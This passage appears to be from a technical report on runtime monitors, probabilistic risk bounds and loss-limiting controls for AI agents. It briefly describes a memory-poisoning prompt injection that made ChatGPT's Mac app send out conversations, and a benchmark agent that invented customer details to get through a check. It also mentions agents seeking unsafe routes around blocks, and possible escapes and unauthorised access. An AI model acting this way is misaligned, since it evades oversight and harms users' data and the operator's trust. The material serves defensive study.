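Agreement between the two versions is evidence that Cedar applies policies as its designers specified, but not that a customer's policy is right or that the customer's data are accurate. For example, the two versions would still agree if a refund rule counted from the wrong date.

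### Checking assumptions while the agent works

A runtime monitor tests an assumption during each real action. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) shows how to derive such a monitor from a verified model. The method is designed for computer-controlled physical systems, and the paper's main example is a water tank.

The tank holds at most m litres and currently contains x. A controller chooses the flow f in litres per second, where a negative value drains the tank, and it chooses again after at most ε seconds. The tank can't overflow in the model if the controller always obeys

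−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε

The proof assumes that the level changes by exactly f litres each second. Let x⁺ be the level measured t seconds later. The monitor then checks

−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε and x⁺ = x + f·t and 0 ≤ t ≤ ε and x ≥ 0 and x⁺ ≥ 0

The first part describes the controller's choice, the second describes how the water behaves, and the third describes the timing. The last two parts require that the level is never negative.

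ModelPlex derives this condition from the statement "some run of the model leads from the old measurements to the new ones". That statement involves a differential equation, so it is hard to evaluate while the tank is filling. Before filling starts, a theorem prover therefore finds an arithmetic condition that implies the statement. If the measurements satisfy this condition, the model could have produced this step, so the safety proof covers the tank's current state.

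Suppose the tank holds 100 litres and contains 90, and ε is 20 seconds. The controller chooses the highest permitted flow, 0.5 litres per second. After 10 seconds the level should be 95 litres, but the sensor reads 97. An alarm set at 100 litres would not go off yet, but the monitor reacts because the real inflow must be 0.7 litres per second, which would bring the level to 104 litres after 20 seconds. A usable monitor also needs some tolerance, since real pipes and sensors are imprecise.

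If the next measurement came only after 20 seconds, the water would already have overflowed. Mitsch and Platzer therefore add a prediction monitor, which assumes a limit on how far the real system can depart from the model. If the inflow can exceed the chosen value by at most 0.3, the controller must satisfy

90 + 20 × (f + 0.3) ≤ 100

and so may choose at most 0.2. Without such a limit, a monitor can still detect deviations when it takes a measurement, but it can't guarantee that a reaction will come in time.

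The payment guard can use the same idea. Its repaired model assumes a fee of 3 per cent, so after each payment the bank's figures should satisfy

charged⁺ − charged ≤ 1.03 × amount

If the fee rises to 4 per cent, a payment of 100 euros costs 104 and violates the condition, even when the total is far below the limit. But if the statement arrives only once a day, the agent may have made 20 such payments before the violation shows up. If the fee never exceeds 10 per cent, each payment could cost up to 7 euros more than the predicted 103, or 140 euros more in all. The operator has to keep that much in reserve or allow fewer payments between statements.

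#### What the guard should do when a check fails

When the condition fails, the proof no longer covers what may happen next, so the guard should switch to a safe response chosen in advance. For the tank, this could mean closing the inlet. The payment guard should refuse new payments, save the evidence and alert a person. It should also keep its record of the limits it has already issued, because charges may still arrive. It should not resume just because one payment looks normal, since the cause of the failure may still be there.

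Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, distinguish between bad decisions and unexpected physical effects. A guard can discard a bad decision before it has any effect, and they prove that a suitable fallback then preserves safety. An unexpected effect shows up in the measurements only after it has begun, so the fallback has to intervene immediately. Similarly, the payment guard can refuse an order but can't take back a fee that the bank has already charged.

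Stopping the agent completely may be unsafe or needlessly expensive. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking whether the agent is still in a situation it was certified for. If it isn't, the system restricts the plan or hands control to a person. In the paper's example, a care robot has to visit three rooms. A clinical procedure restricts access to one of them, so the system removes that visit. It also limits the robot's speed in a dimly lit corridor. Similarly, a payment guard could suspend only foreign payments if those alone cost more than predicted.

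#### What a monitor cannot see

A monitor has no information about what happens between measurements. The water could rise above the limit and fall again before the next reading. Some quantities also can't be measured directly. For example, a car's wheels may slip, so the car doesn't respond exactly to the controller's commands. The 2018 paper handles this by allowing a range of values around each measurement or command and drawing conclusions from other quantities the monitor can observe.

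A wider tolerance range causes fewer false alarms but hides more real deviations, and small deviations can add up. If the payment monitor allows an excess of 50 cents per payment, 200 payments can cost 100 euros more than predicted without triggering an alarm, so the monitor should also compare the running total with the predicted total.

A monitor derived from the model also can't detect a missing requirement. For example, if the specification doesn't require invoices to be genuine, a forged invoice for 500 euros leads to a charge that matches the order and the predicted fee exactly.

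### Independent measurements and judges

Tests derived from a specification can have the same blind spots as the specification. *Text2NGAC* (2026) offers direct evidence of this. It describes a system in which several language models turn written access rules into a formal policy and a verifier checks the result. To test the verifier, the developers inserted mistakes into correct policies. In the first experiment, one of the verifier's checks could not detect invented permissions, because its tests came from the sentences of the written rules and no sentence corresponded to an invented permission. The developers fixed this by linking each permission to the sentences that support it.

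Mutation exposed that blind spot because the developers had thought of adding permissions, but it would not have exposed a kind of mistake that nobody had thought of. Krentsel and colleagues warn that monitors may likewise omit whatever their source documents omit, and they recommend adding independent measurements. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, also count an agent's work as verifiable only if evidence outside the model's own account can confirm its success, its compliance with the rules and its important side effects.

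As with AI reviewers, a test must use evidence from a source independent of the one the guard relies on. Even a test program written by another company will repeat the guard's error if it relies on the payment tool's reply of "100 euros paid" when the bank took 103.

Even with the bank statement, the tester can reintroduce the blind spot by reading only some of the lines. If she searches only for the agent's payment references, she will miss a fee that the bank collects separately at the end of the month. An accountant who has to explain every line would find the fee.

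Independent judges also matter for the policy, because the manager who approved the refund formula may judge new cases by it. The operator should also ask someone else with authority over refunds. The cases should describe events, such as "the courier left the parcel with a neighbour on 21 May", rather than the values the guard derived from them, because a judge who reads only "delivered: 21 May" can't object to the way the shop counts deliveries.

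People with the authority to make decisions have limited time, so Krentsel and colleagues suggest leaving the decisions to them and having AI agents prepare the cases and look for those on which plausible readings of the rules differ. They also advise hiding some of the final test inputs from whoever revises the system, because repeated revisions can otherwise make the system pass the known tests without fixing the underlying mistake.

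## What clean tests say about the remaining risk

A clean series of tests can put an upper limit on how often a specification is wrong, though it cannot show that the specification is right. An operator can calculate one such limit for the environment model and another for the policy, then add an estimate for the guard to get an upper limit on the chance that an action does harm. The main difficulty is knowing when this calculation applies.

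### Adding up the chances of failure

Suppose the guard lets an action through and the result is harmful. By the theorem on world safety, at least one of these things must have happened:

- **The environment model failed (M).** The guard's record no longer describes the world validly, or the action had an outcome that the model doesn't list.
- **The policy failed (P).** The record is valid and complies with the policy, but the responsible people consider the result harmful.
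- **Enforcement failed (E).** The record breaks the policy although the model lists this outcome, so a working guard would have refused the call.

The chance that at least one of several events occurs is never more than the sum of their chances, so

Pr(harm) ≤ Pr(E) + Pr(M) + Pr(P)

The sum of the model's and the policy's failure rates is an upper limit on how often at least one of them fails, whether or not the failures are independent. If the model fails on 0.1 per cent of actions and the policy on 1 per cent, the combined rate is 1.1 per cent when the failures never coincide and 1 per cent when the model fails only where the policy also fails.

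*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes the same precaution for engineering assumptions in general. An engineer who doesn't know what happens when an assumption is false can estimate how often it is false and count every such case as a failure.

An error can also cause harm long after it enters the record, as the missing bank fee did, so Pr(M) must include actions that start from a record that is already wrong. A tester who resets the record before every test would miss these actions, so some tests should begin in the middle of a realistic session.

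### The limit from zero failures

Let p be the chance that a randomly chosen action exposes a failure. The chance that n independent tests all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a long clean series is unlikely. Setting this chance to 5 per cent and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95 per cent confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large n the limit is close to 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

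| Clean tests | Exact limit | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.0998% | 0.1% |

The 95 per cent means that if the true failure rate were above the limit, fewer than 5 in 100 such series of tests would be clean. It is not the probability that the rate is below the limit, which also depends on what the operator had reason to believe before testing. The limit is also not an estimate of the true rate, which may be zero.

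If one of the n tests fails, the limit rises to about 4.7/n. This figure comes from the Clopper–Pearson interval, a more general method that Moon and Varshney mention as a way to bound the risk in conversations with language models. Usually, though, the operator will repair the specification and must then restart the count of clean tests from zero. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault and make a program worse by any amount.

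The formula requires a random sample of the actions that the guard will allow in use. Boundary cases aren't a random sample, because the operator chooses them for being likely to fail. They are better for finding errors, but a clean result on 300 of them can't easily be converted into a failure rate.

### An example with numbers

The payment agent's operator runs 3,000 randomly chosen payments as conformance tests and finds no discrepancy. This limits model failure to 0.1 per cent. The manager then judges 300 randomly chosen payments that the guard allowed and objects to none, which limits policy failure to 1 per cent. For enforcement, the operator assumes one failure in a million actions because the guard has a machine-checked proof. The total is

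0.1% + 1% + 0.0001% = 1.1001%

Each of the two tested limits has at most a 5 per cent chance of misleading the operator in this way, so the chance that at least one does is at most 10 per cent. The operator can therefore have at least 90 per cent confidence in both limits together. For 95 per cent joint confidence, each limit needs 97.5 per cent confidence, which raises their total to about 1.35 per cent.

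At 1,000 payments a month, a total of 1.1 per cent means the operator cannot rule out an average of 11 harmful payments a month. A perfect guard would reduce the total only from 1.1001 to 1.1 per cent. Ten times as many conformance tests would reduce it to about 1 per cent. Ten times as many policy judgments, or 3,000, would reduce it to 0.2 per cent and take the manager 100 hours at two minutes each. Reducing the policy limit to one in a million would take three million judgments, or more than 50 years of full-time work.

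The calculation also assumes that the manager recognises every harmful payment she sees, but she may miss a well-forged invoice that the policy also allows. If she notices only half of the harmful payments, 300 clean judgments put the rate of harmful payments she would notice at no more than 1 per cent, and the rate of all harmful payments at no more than 2 per cent.

The figure of one in a million has the weakest support, because no test produced it. Littlewood and Strigini note that one could in principle assign a chance of error to a proof, but that the number would be hard to choose. Even someone who knew a proof was wrong would not know how often the program fails. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, they complain that nobody collects data on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. They also argue that verification is better evidence that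 a program is perfect than that it has a particular failure rate. For example, an operator might be 99 per cent sure that the guard never fails, and believe that if it does fail, it does so on at most one action in 10,000. Multiplying the remaining 1 per cent of doubt by 1 in 10,000 gives one in a million. If that doubt were ten times as large, the total would still be about 1.1 per cent.

### When the limit no longer applies

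Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability always depends on its environment. The same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and they knew of no way to use reliability measured in one environment to calculate it for another. If the bank introduces a fee tomorrow, the model will go from failing on no payments to failing on all of them, despite the 3,000 clean tests. A new language model or a new task can have a similar effect even if the bank changes nothing, because the agent then requests a different mix of payments.

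An agent that searches for exceptions also changes the mix, and a limit of 0.1 per cent allows rare exceptions that a long search would find. The operator can partly allow for this by letting the agent search as it would in use and testing the actions it finally chooses instead of typical candidates. This still doesn't cover an attacker who picks the request. Moon and Varshney rank safety guarantees by the situations they cover. Distributional guarantees hold for a stated mix of inputs, and universal guarantees hold for every input. The sum above mixes the two, because the proof of the guard covers any request an attacker can cause, whereas the limits on the model and the policy cover only requests like those in the sample.

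### Tests with a shared cause

Suppose an operator runs an agent 1,000 times in the same isolated environment and it never reaches the internet. The formula gives a limit of 0.3 per cent on the chance of an escape, which may be reasonable for further runs of the same agent in the same environment. But if someone configures a new environment for the next project, the 1,000 runs count as only one example of a configuration that held. With n = 1, the limit is 1 − 0.05, or 95 per cent, which is almost no information. Twenty separately configured environments with 50 runs each would give a limit of 14 per cent from the same number of runs. Even this assumes that the runs in each environment would have exposed a faulty configuration, which they can't do if the agent never tries to reach the internet.

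Failures can also share a cause. Anthropic's review found unauthorised access in 6 of 141,006 runs, but all six stemmed from one misunderstanding about internet access, so the ratio is weak evidence of how often environments are misconfigured.

Shared causes of failure limit what extra AI reviewers can find, and they mislead operators most when operators multiply probabilities. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, works through a case in which three versions of a program vote on each result. Each version fails on one input in a million, and an input arrives every second. The chance that at least two versions fail together within an hour is about 1 in 100 million if they fail independently, but it can be as high as about 1 in 100 if they don't.

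Experiments contradict the assumption of independence. Butler and Finelli describe a study in which Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of the same program written separately and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that programmers make similar mistakes and that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. For instance, guards from two companies might both mishandle a payment order that times out, because that case is hard for everyone.

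### Kinds of action that nobody has seen

Operators often test a specification one kind of action at a time, with thorough checks of domestic payments, foreign payments, refunds and so on. They then need to know how often the agent will do something of a kind not on the list. The Good–Turing estimate, which takes its name from the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, answers this from a record of past actions. If N is the number of recorded actions and N₁ the number of kinds that appear exactly once, the chance that the next action is of a new kind is about

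N₁ / N

If the record contains 2,000 actions and 14 kinds appear only once, the estimate is 14/2,000, or 0.7 per cent. Each of those 14 actions is of a kind not found among the other 1,999, so 0.7 per cent of the recorded actions were new compared with the rest. If future actions come from the same source, about the same share will be of kinds not in the record.

The count of 14 is partly luck, and another 2,000 actions could easily have contained 8 or 20 such kinds, which would give 0.4 or 1 per cent. The result also depends on what counts as a kind. Almost every payment is new if the definition includes the exact amount, and almost none are if all payments count as one kind. A useful definition separates actions that the specification might treat wrongly for different reasons, for example by tool, country, currency and type of supplier.

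A cautious operator who has tested actions by kind can treat every action of a new kind as a possible failure and add 0.7 percentage points to the sum. With 10,000 actions a month, about 70 would be of new kinds, few enough for a person to check. An operator who tested a random sample does not need to add this, because new kinds were as likely to appear in the sample as in later use.

### Why tests cannot establish very low failure rates

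Some systems need failure rates far below 1 per cent. The best-known requirement, from civil aviation, allows fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that, at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. An AI service may need a similarly low rate because its agents take so many actions. If they took 100 million actions a day and one in a million was harmful, they would do harm 100 times a day. By the rule of three, showing that fewer than one action in a billion is harmful would take three billion clean tests.

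In 1993, Butler and Finelli calculated that a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight would have to run for 10 billion hours, on average, before a single failure was observed. That is more than a million years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result by asking what someone should believe who starts with no information about the failure rate. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of another t hours without one is

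t₀ / (t₀ + t)

For t = t₀ this is one half, so a year without a failure justifies only even odds on a second year.

Finding and repairing faults doesn't avoid the problem, because frequent faults show up first and the remaining ones are increasingly rare. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running time.

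A good track record gives less assurance than one might expect. If a method has succeeded n times out of n and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). A consultant whose last ten specifications were all correct would therefore have a 1 in 12 chance of getting the next one wrong. Littlewood and Strigini consider even this optimistic, because a new project is rarely quite like the old ones.

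Systems that act rarely are an exception. Butler and Finelli assume that each test takes a tenth of a second. Showing that a system meets the aviation target would then take more than a million years if it receives ten inputs a second, but 16 days if it receives one input a month. A payment agent that makes a few dozen payments a day is closer to the second case, and its operator could simulate a million payments overnight. But, as Littlewood and Strigini observed in 2011, fast simulation moves the doubt to the simulator, which may leave out the bank's fees, and to the program that decides whether each result is correct.

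Littlewood and Strigini also objected to readers who thought they had proposed a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 uses. They had meant that the limit depends on the system and the evidence available, and that engineers can change it. Some regulators do set a fixed limit. The British nuclear power guidelines cited in the 1993 paper did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good its tests and proofs.

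### A separate limit for each action

The limits so far are averages, so they assign the same 1.1 per cent to a 20-euro stationery bill and a 980-euro foreign transfer. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose calculating a limit for each action when the agent requests it.

Their guard works with a list of theories about the world, each of which gives a probability of harm for any action. Every theory τ starts with a weight P(τ), called its prior. After the guard has seen data D, Bayes' rule gives the theory a new weight, its posterior:

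P(τ | D) ∝ P(τ) × P(D | τ)

Theories that predicted the data well gain weight at the expense of the others. Bengio and colleagues have the guard use the highest risk that any plausible theory predicts, because the average over all theories could be low even when the true theory predicts a high risk, if that theory has little weight. They rank the theories by weight and count a theory as plausible if it has at least a share α of the combined weight of itself and all theories ranked above it.

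Suppose the payment agent wants to pay a supplier in a new country, nothing has yet been spent, and experience with other countries leaves three theories about the fee:

| Theory | Weight | Cost of paying 980 euros | Cost of paying 900 euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fee | 0.90 | 980 | 900 |
| 3% fee | 0.08 | 1,009.40 | 927 |
| 20% fee | 0.02 | 1,176 | 1,080 |

With α = 0.05, the guard keeps the first two theories and drops the last, a 20 per cent fee, whose share is only 0.02. It blocks the payment of 980 euros because a 3 per cent fee would take the total past 1,000, even though the average risk over all three theories is 10 per cent. It allows the payment of 900 euros. With α = 0.01, it also keeps the 20 per cent theory and blocks both payments.

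The guarantee holds if α is smaller than δ × P(τ*), where τ* is the true theory and δ is the chance of error that the operator accepts. Then, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the true risk of every action at every time is no higher than the highest risk predicted by a theory that the guard has kept. The proof runs:

1. As data arrive from the true theory, the inverse of that theory's weight does not rise on average.
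2. A positive quantity that does not rise on average has at most a chance δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value.
3. So, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the weight of the true theory always stays above α.
4. All the weights together add up to 1, so the guard keeps every theory whose weight is at least α.
5. The true theory is therefore among those kept, and the highest predicted risk is at least the true risk.

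If the three fee theories started with equal weights, a 95 per cent guarantee would require α to be below 0.05 × 1/3, or about 0.017. The guard would have to use a value such as 0.01 and block the 900-euro payment until it had more evidence against the 20 per cent fee. Bengio and colleagues also prove a version for independent data from an unchanging source, in which a single cautious theory is eventually enough, but the theorem does not specify how much data this requires.

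One test of the guards used a simulated game. An agent chose repeatedly among ten options with unknown rewards, and any reward above a threshold caused an explosion that ended the game. With α close to 0, the guards prevented most explosions by rejecting almost every action, so the agent earned little. With α close to 1, they rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. The game had 1,024 equally weighted theories, so a 95 per cent guarantee would need α to be below about 1 in 20,000, which is low enough that the guards would reject almost every action.

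The guarantee also requires the true theory to be on the list with a weight above zero. The game met this requirement because its list contained every possibility. But a real bank may charge a monthly fee that none of the guard's theories include, which is a probabilistic form of the model gap. Then P(τ*) is zero and no α is small enough. With independent data, the weight would move to the theories that best predict the observations, but a theory can predict everyday charges well and still be wrong about the rare payment that does harm.

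Data also cannot distinguish the theory "harm occurred" from the theory "the system recorded harm" as long as the recording works. Bengio and colleagues show that a sufficiently cautious guard keeps both theories. If the "harm occurred" theory counts tampering with the records as harm, the guard can refuse the first attempt to tamper. Their work leaves other problems open, including how to compute the weights for realistic theories and how to stop an agent from learning to exploit errors in the risk estimate.

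*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes an AI system that would produce such estimates. This "Scientist AI" would estimate how likely statements are to be true and act as a guard for other AI systems. It would not assess situations to which it assigns a probability near zero, because the probability of harm given an event of probability zero is undefined.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, then ask whether training could produce a predictor that systematically understates harm. They prove that the probability of this is at most

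C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with similar training error, and C is the factor by which training can increase that share. They argue only from plausibility that R is tiny, because serious harm would require many coordinated underestimates, and that C is small, because training never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers.

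Even if both are right, the theorem measures harm by the ideal posterior (the one that exact Bayesian reasoning would derive from the training data), not by actual outcomes. Bengio and colleagues exclude harm caused by honest mistakes due to missing data, and they leave open whether the posterior captures the relevant hazards. A predictor could therefore meet every condition of the theorem and still underestimate the risk of a payment because its data contained no information about the monthly fee.

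## Limiting the loss when the specification is wrong

An operator can limit how much a mistake costs without knowing where the mistake is, because the limit can work the same way whatever caused the loss. Setting a limit therefore takes much less knowledge than estimating risk, which depends on what the operator knows about the bank, the suppliers and the agent.

### A prepaid account

Suppose the company opens a separate prepaid account for the payment agent and deposits 1,000 euros. The guard can pay only from this account. Let b be the balance and "charged" everything the bank has taken from the account. Then

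b = 1000 − charged and b ≥ 0 ⟹ charged ≤ 1000

This argument uses neither the guard's own total, "spent", nor the fee. In the earlier example with the missing 3 per cent fee, nine payments of 100 euros would leave only 73 euros, so the bank would decline the tenth. The limit also holds if the agent pays an invoice twice or pays a forged one, although the company can still lose all 1,000 euros that way.

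The argument has a specification of its own, which is smaller but can also be wrong:

- The bank declines every charge above the balance, including its own fees and charges that arrive late. An overdraft would break this assumption.
- Nobody refills the account automatically.
- Neither the agent nor the guard can reach another account.

The second assumption is often false in practice, because an agent that pays suppliers every month needs new money. If the company tops the account up to B euros at regular intervals, and k top-ups take place before anyone notices an error, the loss is at most

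(k + 1) × B

With monthly top-ups to 1,000 euros, an error that nobody notices until after the third top-up could cost 4,000 euros. Weekly top-ups to 250 euros and a check every two weeks would reduce the possible loss to 750 euros, but the agent could then never pay a 400-euro invoice on its own.

The limit must also be one that a faulty component cannot raise. If the guard can order a top-up whenever the balance runs low, a single bug in the guard can defeat both the guard and the balance limit. The account limits only the direct loss. An agent that accepts a two-year subscription by email can commit the company to far more than the balance, and if paying a forged invoice leaves too little money to pay a real one on time, the supplier may charge interest.

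### Narrow credentials

Sending an email costs almost nothing, so the prepaid account does nothing to stop the agent from disclosing 5,000 customers' bank details. For data, the operator can instead limit what the agent is able to read. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists this among its principles as least privilege, which means giving a component only the permissions that its task requires. If the agent's credential opens the records of 40 current suppliers and nothing else, then

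leaked ⊆ readable

and a leak affects at most 40 suppliers. The database has to enforce this, not the agent's instructions. The limit also grows over time. An agent that gets a different 40 records each working day, and keeps what it reads, could disclose 800 after 20 days.

A credential can also restrict where data may go. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses an attack on ChatGPT's Mac app in which a malicious document or website planted instructions in the app's long-term memory. From then on, the app sent the user's conversations to the attacker's server by putting the text into the address of an invisible image. The app could contact any server, whether or not the user's request called for it. A short list of permitted servers would have blocked this route even if nobody recognised the planted instructions.

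Some disclosure happens without any tool call. Ciliberto and colleagues point out that an agent whose model runs on another company's computers sends that company everything it observes, even if a guard checks every action. The operator has to either accept the company as a recipient or run the model elsewhere.

### Delayed and reversible actions

The operator can also delay the agent's actions so that someone has time to notice a mistake. Suppose the bank holds each of the agent's payments until ten the next morning, and at nine an accountant compares them with the company's purchase orders and delivery notes. She can cancel a payment for chairs that never arrived, but she would not discover an unexpected fee, because the bank charges it only when it makes the payment. A delay therefore helps only if the error is visible beforehand and someone checks for it and has the authority to cancel.

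*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for undoing an action and restoring the earlier state exactly. The system must have a complete record of that state, the person or program undoing the action must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. A payment to a fraudster fails the second condition, because the money comes back only if the recipient or a bank cooperates. Disclosing a message fails the third, because restoring a backup doesn't make anyone who read the message forget it.

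Waghmare and Sufi distinguish exact restoration from compensation, which leaves a limited difference that the owner accepts. For example, if a supplier returns a mistaken payment of 100 euros but the bank keeps its 3-euro fee, the company loses 3 euros instead of 103.

Even a successful restoration can do damage. In one experiment, a program undid an agent's edit by restoring a saved copy of the whole file, which also erased a colleague's later changes. A method that merged the versions preserved the colleague's work when the edits were in separate paragraphs, and left overlapping edits for someone to resolve.

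Waghmare and Sufi also rated how reversible the actions of 536 agent tools are. Of the 203 tools that do more than read, they put 115 in the least reversible of five classes. These are draft ratings, prepared with AI assistance. One of the two authors reviewed a sample of 148, mostly by approving an AI model's suggestions. Only 75 of the reviewed ratings matched the draft, and 67 were more cautious. An operator should therefore test an undo procedure before relying on it.

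*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes holding reversible changes in a buffer until the operation has succeeded and passed an audit, and applying stricter controls to irreversible ones such as sending an email. *Parallax* (2026) recommends saving the earlier state before destructive actions and requiring human approval for irreversible effects on outside systems. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works, and fewer still had a way to reverse an outside effect such as a payment.

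### Release in stages

Krentsel and colleagues recommend treating software written by agents as possibly compromised even after it has passed its tests, and using evidence from deployment to revise the specification. An operator can collect that evidence while little is at stake. For the payment agent, the stages might be:

| Stage | What happens | Most the account can lose | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
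| Replay | The guard judges last month's recorded requests | 0 euros | The guard allows a payment that the manager rejects |
| Shadow operation | The agent and guard process new invoices, but an accountant makes the payments | 0 euros | The guard allows a payment that the accountant would not make |
| Small group | The agent pays five suppliers | 100 euros | A charge has no matching order or exceeds the predicted cost |
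| General use | The agent pays all suppliers | 1,000 euros | Either of the small-group conditions occurs, or the bank changes its terms |

Replaying recorded runs takes little enough work that an operator can compare several policies. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 agent runs, some of which contained attacks. In 29 runs, they could link a successful attack to a particular action. A guard that tracked what the agent had already read would have requested approval before all 29 actions, compared with 18 for a simpler rule that only distinguished reading from writing. In 1,209 harmless runs, the guard would have made 1,904 approval requests and the simpler rule 1,895. The guard caught the 11 additional actions because it treated visiting a web page as a possible way for data to leave, so an operator who regards such visits as ordinary reading would see no improvement.

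A replay can also show how much legitimate work a policy would interrupt. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a test on recorded runs in which formal monitors caught most attacks but also raised an alarm in 29.3 per cent of harmless runs. A replay can't show how the agent would have reacted to a refusal, because the recorded actions don't change.

Shadow operation adds new invoices and the current agent, but the agent reads real documents and may disclose them even though it can't pay anyone. The small group is the first stage in which the agent's own orders reach the bank. It should include at least one foreign supplier, because five domestic suppliers would reveal nothing about foreign transfer fees. An attacker has a reason to wait until the account holds more money, so a month without incident at 100 euros is weak evidence that the account would be safe at 1,000.

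The operator should write down the stopping conditions before each stage begins and name someone who can stop the agent without asking for permission, because people tend to find reasons to continue once a system is running. A rule that any contact between supposedly isolated agents ends the run would have left less to the judgement of OpenAI's on-call staff in June 2026. After a stop, the operator should return the corrected specification to replay.

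### The assurance record

These limits depend on promises by different people, who may not know that anyone relies on them. Ciliberto and colleagues propose organising the assumptions as an assurance case, a structured argument that connects each claim about the system to its evidence. They distinguish four ways to treat an assumption:

- **Proof.** A mathematical argument derives it from stated premises.
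- **Assigned responsibility.** A named party undertakes to keep it true.
- **Mitigation.** Tests, monitoring or independent checks make a failure less likely or less harmful.
- **Accepted risk.** The parties know that it may be false, or that the protection is incomplete, and go ahead anyway.

An assumption can receive more than one treatment. For the payment agent with its prepaid account, a short record might look like this:

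| Assumption | Treatment | Evidence | Owner | Void if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The guard keeps "spent" at or below 1,000 | Proved | Machine-checked proof | Guard's developer | Anyone changes the guard's code, policy or model |
| The bank declines charges above the balance | Assigned | Account terms and a declined test payment | Bank | The bank changes the terms or adds an overdraft |
| The agent can reach no other account | Mitigated | Attempts to reach other accounts with the agent's permissions | IT department | Anyone adds a tool, password or network connection |
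| A payment costs at most 3 per cent more than its amount | Mitigated | Daily comparison with the bank statement | Accountant | The bank announces a new fee or a charge exceeds the prediction |
| Invoices are genuine | Accepted, up to 1,000 euros | Past fraud losses | Finance manager | A forged invoice gets through or the company raises the balance |
| The model's provider keeps invoice data confidential | Assigned and partly accepted | Contract with the provider | Data protection officer | The company changes providers or the provider changes its terms |

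The last column helps the operator judge the effect of later changes. If the bank offers the company an overdraft, the second row shows that accepting it would remove the limit on the account. The proof in the first row would remain valid, but it covers only the guard's own total. If the developer updates the guard, the proof no longer applies, but the bank's limit remains. The cap of 1,000 euros depends on the second and third rows and on a rule against automatic top-ups, so the operator should check these most often.

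Ciliberto and colleagues stress that a provider's agreement to answer for failures settles who bears the consequences, but doesn't replace evidence for the assumption that the provider keeps its limits. They also suggest recording in advance how to respond to a failure. For instance, a mismatch between the guard's orders and the bank statement could trigger a refund from reserved funds. Such a remedy needs the same analysis as any other tool, because a charge that the bank posts a day late could trigger a refund that nobody owes.

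### The verifier tax

Caution can leave work unfinished. The survey by Dantas and colleagues highlights a finding called the verifier tax, that blocking most of an agent's unsafe actions did not reliably lead it to complete tasks safely. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) reported this in *The Verifier Tax*, using τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers under a written policy. They ran 50 airline tasks and 115 shop tasks three times each with two fairly small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B.

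Each model worked in three arrangements, for a total of 2,970 runs. In the first, the model's actions took effect immediately. In the second, the model also played a planner and a verifier, which could reject an action and ask for another. The third gave the verifier the policy's safety rules as well. Sah and colleagues then divided the successful runs into safe ones and ones in which the agent had broken a rule. The table compares the first arrangement with the third, in per cent of all runs:

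| Model and setting | Safe success, no verifier | Safe success, verifier with rules | Unsafe success, no verifier | Unsafe success, verifier with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 0.0 | 0.0 | 22.7 | 23.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 0.0 | 0.6 | 21.2 | 20.9 |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 0.7 | 4.7 | 28.0 | 20.7 |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 2.6 | 2.9 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

Sah and colleagues report that the verifier intercepted up to 94.1 per cent of non-compliant actions. The two arrangements with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) as the one without.

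Dantas and colleagues list the claim as "Enforcement reduces SSR", where SSR is the safe success rate, but the original numbers don't support this wording. With the verifier and its rules, safe success was the same in one case and slightly higher in the other three. The rate was already close to zero when nothing blocked the agents. The survey also attributes the low rate to agents looking for other unsafe routes after a block, but the clearest example comes from a run without a verifier. A customer hesitated to give personal details, so the agent tried "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the simulated shop accepted it.

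The 94.1 per cent figure, for GPT-OSS-20B in the shop, is also hard to interpret. Nearly all successful runs under the verifier still contained a violation, but the verifier and the later audit may have counted different things. The verifier was also the same language model that had proposed the action, and after three consecutive rejections the system let the last proposal through. This happened in only 28 runs, so it explains little of the result, but a guard that enforces a formal policy would never let a rejected action through.

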